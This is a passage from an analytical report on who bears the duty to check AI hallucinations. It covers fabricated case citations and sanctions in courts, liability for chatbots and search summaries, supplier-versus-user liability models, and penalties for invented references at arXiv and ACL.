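| *Noland v. Land of the Free* (California) | The court | Refused fees to the opponent |

Some courts went beyond monetary penalties. In *Support Community*, the court let the defendant refile its motion without the fake citations but barred it from replacing them. In *Flycatcher*, the court entered judgment against a defendant whose lawyer had ignored a warning from the co-defendant's lawyers, then filed more AI-generated material and given the judge untrue answers.

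Fee awards make a lawyer who files carelessly pay for the opponent's check, which seems fair, but they reimburse only checks that find an error. If one brief in fifty contains a fabricated citation, a firm that checks all fifty may recover the cost of one check, and its clients pay for the other forty-nine. Lawyers usually have another reason to check, because showing that the other side's authorities do not support its argument is a good way to win.

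An opponent's check can also find errors that a producer's own system missed. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell wrote to a New York bankruptcy court about errors in an emergency motion. The firm had policies and training on AI use, but its lawyers had not followed the policies. Barago notes that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had found the errors and reported them to Sullivan & Cromwell, which then corrected the motion.

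A few judges have also criticised lawyers who missed an opponent's errors. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports on *Nuvola v. Wright*, in which a Minnesota trial court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked the other side's fictional citations. The court said that lawyers' duty to respond to each other's arguments includes "a basic cite-check of the cases cited by the other side". But it did not punish the lawyer, because he had cited no fake cases himself. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the federal appeals court in Chicago said that an opponent's failure to catch such errors also gave it pause, "albeit to a lesser degree". Neither court penalised the lawyers it criticised, so neither imposed a full duty to verify.

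Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told ABA Journal that it would be "somewhat of a slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own submissions are accurate. Rule 11 and Model Rule 3.3 cover what a lawyer signs or tells the court, and these lawyers had signed nothing false. Punishing them would also impose further expense on a party that had already lost money through someone else's carelessness.

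The law professor April Dawson replies that lawyers owe their clients competent and zealous advocacy, which includes carefully reading the cases an opponent relies on, and that anyone who tries to read a fictional case will discover that it does not exist. Wilkinson partly agrees. He says lawyers used to look up an opponent's citation mainly when it seemed questionable or mattered to the dispute, and that judges now expect more.

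Dawson's argument works best for citations that matter to the outcome. Both sides often agree on routine points, such as the standard an appeals court should apply, and a client gains nothing from paying a lawyer to look up the cases cited for them. A fake case cited for such a point still harms the court, which may repeat it. The duty of competence is owed to the client, so it gives the opposing lawyer little reason to protect the court from that harm. That duty better supports denying fees to lawyers who missed the errors than fining them.

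### When the fake case reaches the order

A party that misses an opponent's error can also lose the chance to make an argument. *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, a set of panel materials from the State Bar of California, includes a March 2026 appeal court opinion about a dog called Kyra. Joan Torres Campos wanted to share custody of Kyra with a former partner, Leslie Munoz. Munoz's lawyer, a cousin working for free, refused in a letter that relied on *Marriage of Twigg* and *Marriage of Teegarden*, which it presented as custody cases. *Twigg* does not exist, and the real *Teegarden* has a different date and citation and concerns spousal support.

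Torres's lawyer did not notice that two of the cited cases were fictional. The court decided against Torres and asked his lawyer to draft the order. The draft cited both cases as grounds for denying Torres custody, and the commissioner who had heard the case approved it.

Torres's side did not point out the problem until its second attempt to revive the appeal, which the court had dismissed for lack of an opening brief. Munoz's lawyer called the accusation baseless and supplied a decision date and two more references for *Twigg*, all fictitious. When the court asked for a copy of the case, she admitted that it did not exist. Munoz said she had found *Twigg* in an article on Reddit that a friend had sent her. The lawyer said that she herself had assumed someone had already vetted the citations, because they were part of the lower court's official record.

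The appeal court agreed that the order wrongly relied on fictional cases, but let it stand. It held that Torres had forfeited the objection because his own lawyer had drafted the order and had not told the lower court that the cases were fake. The appeal court could have overlooked the forfeiture, but said that doing so would excuse the lawyer's breach of duty. It also sanctioned Munoz's lawyer.

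This is a harsh result for Torres, who had no more reason than the court to suspect his lawyer's draft. Other courts have treated clients more leniently. The judges in *Whiting* declined to sanction the client because they had no evidence that he took part in the misconduct, and the *Noland* court considered the leasing agent's appeal on its merits partly because nothing suggested she knew what her lawyer had done. The decision against Torres is also a limited precedent for recipients, because his lawyer received a bad citation and then became a producer by putting it in a draft order, and the court relied on failures in both roles.

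Under a California standard in effect since September 2025, judges who use generative AI should take reasonable steps to verify the material, including anything others prepare on their behalf. The appeal court read this as applying only when judges or their own staff use AI, but said it is "equally important" for judges who do not use AI to verify the citations in lawyers' draft orders. The usual consequence of a judge's mistake is reversal by a higher court, but the forfeiture prevented that in this case.

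Courts have reasons for wanting others to check citations first. American judges rely on the parties to present the issues, and the Minnesota court in *Nuvola* objected to being "left as the last line of defense" against fictional cases. The California Court of Appeal pointed out that when judges have to chase citations, this also delays other people's cases, some of which already take years to decide. But a judge is the last person who can keep a fake case out of a ruling, and a draft order needs closer attention than a brief because the opponent may have no reason to challenge it.

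### Whether software can do the checking

Courts would have less need to decide who should check for invented cases if AI models stopped producing them. Liu and colleagues at Princeton gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations in the responses. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference did not match. The hallucination rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for the best versions of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

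Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones. The typical case that GPT-3.5 cited was a landmark with over 500 later citations, while the typical case that one version of GPT-4o cited had 105. Obscure cases take longer to verify, so a lower error rate does not necessarily mean less checking. The experiment did not test the models of 2026.

The same team built a test of how well AI models find such errors, using 1,300 excerpts. A thousand come from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and the researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 are language models' statements of what a case decided. The researchers checked these by hand and found only 42 correct. They kept 390 of the 1,300 excerpts for the final test.

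GPT-5's catch rate of 84.4% with search was the highest in the test, but its F1 score was only 55.0%. F1 combines the catch rate with precision, the share of flagged passages that really contain an error:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate ÷ (precision + catch rate)

With a precision of 40.8%, this gives 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 ÷ 1.252, or 55%. The score is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a tool cannot score well by flagging everything. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 had the best F1 score, 68.8%.

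For every 100 errors in the test, GPT-5 found about 84 and raised about 122 false alarms. Claude Code found about 63 and raised about 20. F1 weights the catch rate and precision equally, which may not suit the person checking. A lawyer reviewing a brief before filing might prefer GPT-5, because dismissing a false alarm takes a few minutes and missing a fake case can cost $10,000. A judge with hundreds of filings to screen might prefer Claude Code.

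False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in practice. About a quarter of the citations in the full set of excerpts contained an error, far more than in most briefs. If only one citation in forty contained an error, and each tool caught errors and flagged correct passages at the same rates, only about one in five of Claude Code's flags would be right, and about one in twenty of GPT-5's.

Length is another difficulty. The median excerpt had two case citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had 193 pages and over 1,000 citations. Even on short excerpts, GPT-5 often reached its limit of 30 steps before it finished, which accounted for 36.7% of the missed errors the researchers analysed. Besides planted errors, the agent found more than ten citation errors that human lawyers had made in the original briefs.

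### What the case counts can show

Liu and colleagues identified over 1,000 court filings with hallucinated citations by combining their own research with public datasets, including Charlotin's. Charlotin's database has since grown to 2,334 cases (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026), up from about 712 at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025).

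But the quarterly numbers have started to fall. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. He credits mostly better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not many cases, all things considered.

Part of the decline may disappear as he finds more cases. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390 for 2026, which leaves 944 from earlier years. The database held only about 712 cases at the end of 2025, so he must have added some 230 of those earlier cases since then, and the counts for recent quarters may grow in the same way.

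The counts still don't show what share of filings with hallucinations courts catch, because nobody knows how many they miss. If courts noticed and wrote about 90% of these filings, 2,334 cases would mean about 2,600 filings in total. If they noticed and wrote about 1%, the total would be more than 230,000. A falling count could mean that lawyers are citing fewer fake cases, that courts have stopped writing about them, or that the errors have become harder to spot.

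One entry shows an error getting past a court. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a Kansas judge warned a litigant about AI without establishing whether the brief contained any hallucinations. Charlotin ran the brief through his own checking software, which identified at least two, along with several misrepresented sources. To estimate how often opponents and judges catch such errors, researchers would have to check a random sample of filings this way, confirm the results by hand, and then see which errors the opponent or the judge had raised.

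Such a study would also show who finds the errors. Charlotin's table lists the court, the party that used AI, the type of error and the penalty, but not who noticed the error. Opponents raised the errors in most of the cases in the table of fee decisions above, but Barago chose those cases to show why lawyers should check, so they are weak evidence about filings in general. An opinion can also be unclear about who noticed the errors. In the main text of *Whiting*, the judges say they noticed problems when they reviewed the briefs, but in a footnote they say that a remark in the city's brief prompted their order.

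### People without lawyers

Hicks notes that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people who represent themselves. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) classed 64% of 100 British entries this way and 18% as involving lawyers. The entries include confirmed, suspected and disputed incidents. Lee warns that the percentages do not show which group makes more errors. Determining that would require knowing how many filings each group made and how closely courts read them.

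Rule 11 formally places the same duty on litigants without lawyers, but courts enforce it more gently against them. Of 50 entries in Charlotin's database dated between 9 and 23 January 2026, 28 involved people without lawyers. The database records a warning or no penalty in 21 of those 28, compared with 9 of the 22 that involved lawyers or prosecutors. The sample is small, and some of the cases were still going on.

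Leniency toward litigants without lawyers makes sense under the Hand formula, since checking is a greater burden for them, and Rule 11 requires only an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances. Many of these litigants also do not know that AI can invent cases. Liu and colleagues fear that tougher sanctions would drive them away from AI altogether, although they may have the most to gain from it. Liu and colleagues recommend that courts explain the risks in their guides for these litigants and that governments make case law free to search.

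Leniency also leaves more of the checking to the recipients. If a litigant cannot check citations and the court will not punish them for failing to, the opponent and the judge have to treat every citation as unverified. Lee quotes a passage that calls for "extreme caution" with submissions from litigants in person that refer to earlier cases. The opponent may have no lawyer either, which leaves only the judge to check the citations.

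Free tools could help on both sides. The Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, builds some that compare AI output with real court records. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges' law clerks could use such software to screen filings as they arrive. When someone files without a lawyer, the court would then make the first reliable check. It has access to the sources and someone who can tell a fake case from one that is merely missing from a free database.

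## When can an AI company, or a business using its tools, leave the checking to the customer?

A business can leave the checking to its customer when the customer has good reason to doubt the output and a fair chance of checking it. This is much harder to justify when the output describes the business's own prices or services. Lawyers owe duties to the court, but a customer who relied on a wrong answer usually has to sue for the loss, and the case often depends on whether relying on the answer was reasonable.

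### Reasonable reliance

Negligent misrepresentation means causing someone a loss by carelessly giving them false information. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised the American rules in its Restatement (Second) of Torts. Someone who supplies information in the course of business, for others to use in their own business, must take reasonable care. If they don't, and the information is false, they must compensate those who lost money by justifiably relying on it. A recipient who carelessly relied on the information recovers nothing under the Restatement, although some states only reduce the award.

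The rule for deliberate falsehood protects the recipient more. If a seller lies that a piece of land has no mortgage on it, the buyer can recover even if they could have exposed the lie by checking a public register across the street. The buyer loses this protection only if they knew the truth or ignored something obvious, such as a missing eye on a horse sold as sound.

AI errors usually fall under the first rule, because nobody at the company knew that the particular answer was false. A company comes much closer to the second rule if it learns that its chatbot is giving customers a wrong answer and doesn't fix it. It would then have little basis for objecting that the customer failed to check.

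### An airline's chatbot and a false accusation

In November 2022 the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already travelled. The answer was wrong, though it linked to a page with the correct rule. Moffatt bought two tickets for $1,630.36 and applied for the discount, which the airline refused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

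Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada argued that the correct information was on its website. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada also cited its contract terms but did not supply them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a well-drafted term would have protected it.

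In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), by contrast, a Georgia court ruled for the AI company without a trial. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group on whose board he sat. The summary falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling from the foundation, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Riehl knew within an hour and a half of further research that the statement was untrue.

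As Tedone (2026) points out in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, the court gave three reasons for ruling against Walters, each sufficient on its own. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not recover damages.

| | *Moffatt* | *Walters* |
|---|---|---|
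| Who sued | The customer who relied on the output | A person the output described |
| Subject of the output | The airline's own fares | A lawsuit that ChatGPT had said it could not open |
| Warnings | The decision mentions none | Repeated warnings about errors |
| Did the reader believe it? | Yes | No |
| Loss | $650.88 | None |
| Evidence of care | None from the airline | OpenAI's expert, whom Walters did not rebut |

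Because Riehl checked the output and rejected it, the ruling is weak authority against a reader who believes a chatbot and loses money. The court also relied on his knowledge from experience that ChatGPT could invent things. AEI, an American think tank, notes that Riehl had also received a more specific warning from ChatGPT that it could not access the internet or the link he had given it.

The post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, says the claim was so weak that the case offers only limited lessons. But it adds that lawsuits like this are pointless if disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims.

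Walters argued that releasing a system known to make mistakes was itself negligent. The court rejected this argument because it would amount to strict liability, and noted that he offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done. A claimant might have a stronger negligence argument if they could show that OpenAI skipped an affordable precaution, such as running a search before its system produces a claim that a named person committed a crime.

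### Chatbots and search summaries in German courts

Three German rulings from May and June 2026 deal with businesses that said the public knew not to trust AI. The first, from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, concerned Aesthetify, which offers cosmetic treatments. Its chatbot had falsely told a visitor that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The court prohibited the company from repeating such claims, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case.

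Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had trained it only on accurate text, and that people knew AI made mistakes and would look at the doctors' correct profiles anyway, but it lost on every claim. After the complaint, the company had stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter, and the court took this as proof that it controlled what the chatbot told customers. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the decision and *Moffatt* together as a sign that judges will treat chatbots like the fixed text on a website.

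The second ruling went against Google. In response to a search about a Munich publisher, Google's AI Overview, a summary shown with search results, answered "Yes" and described scams. It mixed up the publisher and a subsidiary with other companies, and the connection appeared on none of the linked pages. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held that the overview was Google's own statement and issued an interim injunction barring Google from repeating most of the claims.

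Google argued that users could check the links and knew they had to. The court accepted that this might be true but held that being able to disprove a statement does not normally release whoever made it from liability. It compared the overview to the front page of a newspaper, whose publisher is liable even to people who read no further. It added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

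*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026) quotes Google repeating in its reply that "people can dig deeper and verify". It also cites an analysis by the AI company Oumi, in which 91% of the overviews' answers were correct, but the linked sources failed to support 56% of those correct answers. Users who try to verify an answer may therefore be unable to confirm it from the linked sources, even when it is correct.

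Another problem with relying on users to check is that the people harmed, like Walters in Georgia, were neither the producer nor the recipient. Someone who reads that a publisher runs scams has little reason to check, because they can buy a book elsewhere and lose little if the accusation is false. The publisher bears the harm but cannot check what Google tells each user.

The ruling does not clearly require Google to verify every overview in advance. The publishers had complained before going to court, and the judges suggested that a duty to check might begin only with such a complaint. They added that Google could compare an overview with its sources but had not done so even after the complaint.

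A few days later, a regional court in Berlin (LG Berlin II, 2026) dismissed a perfume company's application over AI-generated content about imitations of its perfumes. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the court thought users understood the output as a summary of other people's websites, and declined to treat it as the search engine's own commercial communication. The case involved trademarks and unfair competition, so it does not directly contradict the Munich ruling on false accusations.

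*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) nevertheless describes German courts as converging on liability, citing two 2025 decisions from Frankfurt and Hamburg alongside those from Hamm and Munich. It omits the Berlin decision, which makes the courts look more united than they are. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management, and the Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

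### Product liability and the limits of a warning

The revised EU Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It also extends the definition of a product to software, including AI systems (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026, *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*). Software is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Claimants must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but courts can presume the defect or the link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

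Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability in a contract. According to the directive's preamble, a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. But a court can reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so an obvious and specific warning may still lower what the manufacturer owes.

However, the directive offers little help with most of the errors discussed so far. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. Only individuals can claim, and not for purely financial loss. It would not cover Moffatt's overpriced tickets or a company's loss from a faulty market analysis.

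The preamble also states that information is not a product. If a medical chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, its maker might argue that the information caused the harm, while the patient would blame the software that produced it. American courts have long made a similar distinction for books. University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Negligent AI Speech* summarises a 2023 essay by the legal scholar Jane Bambauer, who argued that courts should start by treating AI output like search results or mass media, whose makers generally owe readers no duty of care over false content. She accepted that the duties of a professional adviser might come to apply to specialised systems for medicine or law.

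A warning is more useful to the recipient when it is specific. A reader who sees "I cannot open this link" knows what is wrong and what to do about it. But when a notice that AI can make mistakes appears under every answer, readers can't tell which answers need checking, so they have to check them all or risk relying on a wrong one.

### Should the supplier or the user pay?

De Chiara and colleagues ask whether the supplier of an AI system or the expert who uses it should pay when a hallucination harms a third party. The expert might be a doctor choosing between an established drug and a risky operation. The operation is worth V to the doctor, but with probability q it goes badly, in which case the patient suffers harm H and the doctor suffers a reputational loss d. The AI, which recommends one option, is reliable with probability ρ. Otherwise its answer is a coin toss, so the recommendation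 is right with probability (1 + ρ)/2.

The doctor can pay k for a check that finds a hallucination with probability m and never raises a false alarm. The supplier can spend money to raise ρ, but the doctor cannot see how much it spends.

If the doctor is liable, the doctor makes the right decisions about when to check and when to operate, because all the costs fall on the person deciding. But the supplier does nothing to improve the system, since it pays for no harm and cannot charge more for accuracy that nobody can see. If the supplier is liable, it improves the system until one more unit of reliability costs as much as the compensation it saves:

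marginal cost of reliability = qH/2, if the doctor does not check

marginal cost of reliability = (1 − m)qH/2, if the doctor checks

When m is 80%, a supplier that expects the doctor to check has only a fifth of the incentive it would otherwise have to improve its system. Better human checking can therefore lead to worse AI. The doctor usually takes less care too, because someone else pays for the harm. A doctor with a lot of reputation to lose may still check, sometimes more than is worthwhile.

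The paper illustrates the model with V = 4, d = 4, H = 20, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2, together with a formula for the cost of improving the system. With these figures, a liable doctor ignores an AI that is right less than 57% of the time, checks its favourable recommendations if it is right between 57% and 95% of the time, and follows it unchecked above that. If the supplier is liable, the doctor never checks. Working through the example gives these total gains for the two sides, after compensation and all other costs:

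| How often the AI is right before the supplier improves it | Total gain if the doctor is liable | Total gain if the supplier is liable |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 75% | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| 85% | 1.74 | 1.78 |
| 90% | 2.04 | 2.19 |

The threshold is about 83%. More generally, De Chiara and colleagues prove that for these high-risk activities, making the expert liable can be better than making the supplier liable only when it leads the expert to check. Once the technology is good enough, making the supplier liable is always better, so the best rule may change as AI improves.

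The result depends heavily on experts being unable to see how accurate a system is. If they could, they would pay more for a better one, and making the experts liable would give the best outcome on both counts. Published benchmarks reveal some of this, though a doctor may learn little from them about a system's accuracy for a particular kind of patient. The model also has a single supplier, whose only reason to invest is liability. Real suppliers compete for customers and can lose them over errors, which weakens the case for making suppliers liable.

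De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the supplier liable only if the expert checked. This rule encourages checking but can encourage too much, because some experts would check only to shift liability to the supplier. Courts would have to establish whether the expert had really checked. And if the AI were good enough that experts stopped checking, the supplier would again have no reason to improve it.

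### Dividing the work by contract

The model leaves out contracts between the two sides, which often settle the matter in practice. *AI Deliverables and Liability*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, proposes a split for work that a vendor produces with AI under contract, such as code or a financial model. The vendor is responsible for meeting the specification, using approved tools and testing the result. The customer is responsible for its own data and instructions, for later changes, and for decisions made without a review that it had agreed to carry out. Morgan Lewis advises both vendors and customers on such contracts, so it has a commercial interest in detailed ones.

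A software vendor would be liable for a security flaw already in the code it delivered and tested. The customer would bear the risk if it modified the code without testing it again. The vendor would first get a chance to correct ordinary defects, and its liability for them would fall under the contract's general cap.

Responsibility is less clearly divided between vendor and customer when the output is delivered with an error that the agreed review would have caught. Morgan Lewis would exclude claims that result from a customer's failure to carry out an agreed safeguard, so a vendor could shift much of the checking to the customer by writing a broad review clause. A customer would do better to agree to check specific things it understands, such as whether a forecast uses the right sales figures.

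Harry Raworth, co-founder of the legal AI company Mary Technology, argues in *Legal AI vendors should share the verification burden* (2026) that vendors should have a separate responsibility to make checking practical, though he accepts that lawyers must answer for what they file. He says a lawyer should be able to open the source of each claim in context and see which documents the system searched, which it could not read and what it failed to find. He cites a survey of 850 senior legal professionals in which 67% worried that the cost of human checking could outweigh the time AI saves.

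Raworth's company sells software that keeps gaps and contradictions in the record visible, so his proposal favours its product. He also names no penalty for a vendor that makes checking difficult, so the proposal falls short of a duty to verify. But the trial he suggests is useful whoever sells the software. A law firm runs the product on an old case whose gaps the firm already knows, then measures how long its lawyers need to turn the output into something they would use.

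### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte Australia had a contract worth about A$440,000 to review a computer system that applies automatic penalties to welfare recipients. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published Deloitte's report in July 2025. In October, the Associated Press reported that Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, had found up to 20 errors in it, including references to academic works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

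Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong. A corrected version of the report appeared in October, with a disclosure that Deloitte had used a generative AI system. The company agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

Under Morgan Lewis's split, the vendor is responsible for these errors because the references were false on delivery and the client had supplied none of them. The department could have looked up the references before publishing the report, but it was paying Deloitte for a finished review. Rudge had no contract with either the department or Deloitte. One of the first errors he noticed was a book attributed to a law professor at his university, and he knew the subject well enough to doubt that she had written it.

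## How does science publishing divide the duty among authors, reviewers and publishers?

In science publishing, authors are responsible for everything in their papers. In 2026, the preprint site arXiv and a leading conference on language technology adopted harsh penalties for authors who had clearly not checked their references. Moderators and reviewers can block a paper, but few are required to look up its references, and they miss most invented ones.

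### arXiv's one-year ban

Authors who post on arXiv are responsible for incorrect references and misleading content even when an AI tool generated them. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chaired its computer science section, announced the penalty in posts that 404 Media quoted. If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check a language model's output, arXiv bans them for a year. After the ban, it takes their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has already accepted them. Such evidence includes invented references and chatbot remarks left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in a table with the real numbers.

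According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, said that authors could ask for reinstatement after the year. Those who had to show peer-reviewed work first typically faced no further restriction after three such papers, he said. arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can report any it misses.

arXiv usually holds all co-authors jointly responsible, much as the Wyoming judge in *Wadsworth* fined every lawyer whose signature was on the filing. It makes an exception for people whose names someone added without their consent. If one member of a collaboration of thousands posts a faulty paper without clearance, arXiv lets the collaboration find and punish that member, whom it may also suspend itself. Both exceptions spare people who had no chance to check.

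The penalty shifts the job of checking a banned author's later papers to journals and conferences, which often fail to look up references too. It may therefore do little to stop invented references.

### ACL's rejection of accepted papers

The organisers of ACL 2026, the language technology conference, rejected more than 100 already accepted papers for citing works that did not exist. They had earlier rejected some other submissions in which reviewers spotted non-existent references. An automated system flagged the accepted papers during the final checks before publication, and senior organisers confirmed the problems by hand. ACL explained that it could run such a system at that stage because accepted papers no longer had to be anonymous.

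The conference expects authors to "manually confirm the existence and relevance of every cited source", and its rule applies whether a person or an AI made up the reference. The Sixth Circuit took the same view of legal briefs in *Whiting*. arXiv's penalty is narrower because it depends on evidence that the authors used AI. That is hard to prove if they could have copied a fake reference from elsewhere.

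ACL's executive later decided that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process, so they lose their places at the 2026 conference and have to be reviewed again.

In January 2026 Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe had argued against penalties of this kind in *HalluCitation Matters*. They examined 17,842 papers from ACL and two related conferences and found 295 with at least one non-existent reference, 275 of them from 2025. They point out that some authors pick up fake references from databases they trust. One paper, for example, cited a non-existent study of attacks on chatbots that is listed in Google Scholar. Sakai and colleagues would rather give authors a tool to check references before submission, and ask for corrections when a few errors remain.

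A faulty database explains how a fake reference got into a paper, but the author still cited a work without opening it. Sakai and colleagues accept this, so they disagree with ACL more about the size of the penalty than about who should have checked the reference.

Their results also show why a person has to confirm what software flags. Their program flagged references in 2,950 papers, and only 295 of these turned out to contain a fake. When it flagged a single reference in a paper, it was right about 5% of the time, compared with 77% for papers with four or more flagged references. A conference that rejected papers on the strength of this program alone would have been wrong nine times out of ten. (ACL's own system may be more accurate.)

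### Whether one fake reference discredits a paper

Dietterich justified arXiv's ban by arguing that if authors clearly did not check AI output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". The board of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has taken a milder view. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and fabricated citations, checked more than 4,000 papers from the 2025 conference and found over 100 fabricated citations in at least 53 of them. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that each of these papers had passed three or more reviewers. The board replied that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. For example, an author might have given an AI model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference.

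The board is right that a bad reference does not change the result of an experiment. But readers can rarely repeat the experiment, so they judge a paper partly by signs of care, and a reference that nobody looked up suggests a lack of it. There is some evidence that carelessness with references accompanies other problems. Zhao and colleagues found that by August 2025 invented references were 4.5 times as common in manuscripts that arXiv rejected as in those it accepted, although arXiv's moderators do not audit reference lists. GPTZero's chief executive said about half of the affected NeurIPS papers were probably AI-generated or had involved a lot of AI.

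Neither finding shows that the papers' results were wrong. A fake reference is a good reason to examine the rest of a paper closely, but that takes an expert's time. arXiv and ACL save that time by treating the fake reference itself as grounds for a penalty.

### Enforcing the rule on 40,000 papers a month

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can apply its ban widely. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he says that staff would have to judge each case and respond to appeals, and that thousands of papers a year may contain invented references. He adds that if arXiv punishes only a few authors, the rest have little reason to start checking.

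The harsher the penalty, the fewer fabricated citations arXiv has to catch to give authors a reason to check. Suppose that checking a paper's references takes two hours, that one in twenty papers drafted with AI contains a fabricated citation, and that an author would give up 400 hours of work to avoid the ban. Checking is then worth the author's time if arXiv catches more than one in ten of the papers with fabricated citations. A harsh penalty can therefore work even if enforcement is patchy, but it then falls on a few unlucky authors for something that many others also did.

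Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomes the ban, because science has many rules and few ways to enforce them. She thinks it is aimed mainly at paper mills, businesses that sell papers to researchers. But most invented references appear in papers that have only a few of them, so the ban could also catch many ordinary authors.

Confirming suspect references is slow. For *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 16 people took about a month to check 2,530 flagged citations, or roughly 160 each. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 3,353 invented references appeared on arXiv in August 2025. Checking that many at the same pace would take more than twenty people about a month. A ban requires only one confirmed fake per paper, which reduces the work, but false alarms add to it.

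arXiv has also limited how much each author can send. According to Gault (2026), a reporter at 404 Media, monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. In October arXiv capped authors at two submissions a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Dietterich said that a fairly small share of authors were sending many low-quality papers, which could delay everyone else's by days or weeks.

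The cap fills the gap that Shavell found in negligence rules, because without it, an author who checks every reference could still overload the moderators with thin papers. So far the cap has not reduced total submissions. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) puts October's figure at 42,000. However, one month is too short to judge the cap, and the cap does not limit the number of authors.

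### How many invented references get through

Zhao and colleagues checked the references in papers from 2020 to 2025 in four large collections. They searched for each reference's title in an index built from two open databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1%. They then used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources, repaired badly extracted titles and searched again, which left 1.54% without a match. Finally, they looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

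A reference that fails all these searches may still be real, because databases miss some obscure works and software misreads some titles. The researchers therefore do not label any single reference as invented. They treat the unmatched share up to late 2022, before language models came into wide use, as the normal error rate of their method, and count only the excess over it. In simplified form:

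invented references = (unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models) × number of references

| Collection | Papers studied | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing preprints) | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science, law and humanities preprints) | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
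| PubMed Central (biomedical journal papers) | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The PubMed Central papers are a 10% sample, and the monthly number is an estimate for the whole collection. The total for the four collections in 2025 is 146,932 invented references, if the trend up to August continued until December.

A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University, by contrast, looked for individual fabricated references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the team found them in one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rate rose steeply, but from a much lower level than in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample. It was about 0.2% of papers in 2025, while the share of papers in Zhao's sample with a small proportion of unmatched references rose by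 1.4 percentage points.

The two teams studied different sets of papers, but their methods probably explain part of the gap. An excess includes anything else that became more common after 2022, such as references to real papers whose titles a chatbot garbled, while Topaz's team tried to exclude formatting discrepancies. If garbled titles are common, the NeurIPS board's innocent explanation applies to more of the references.

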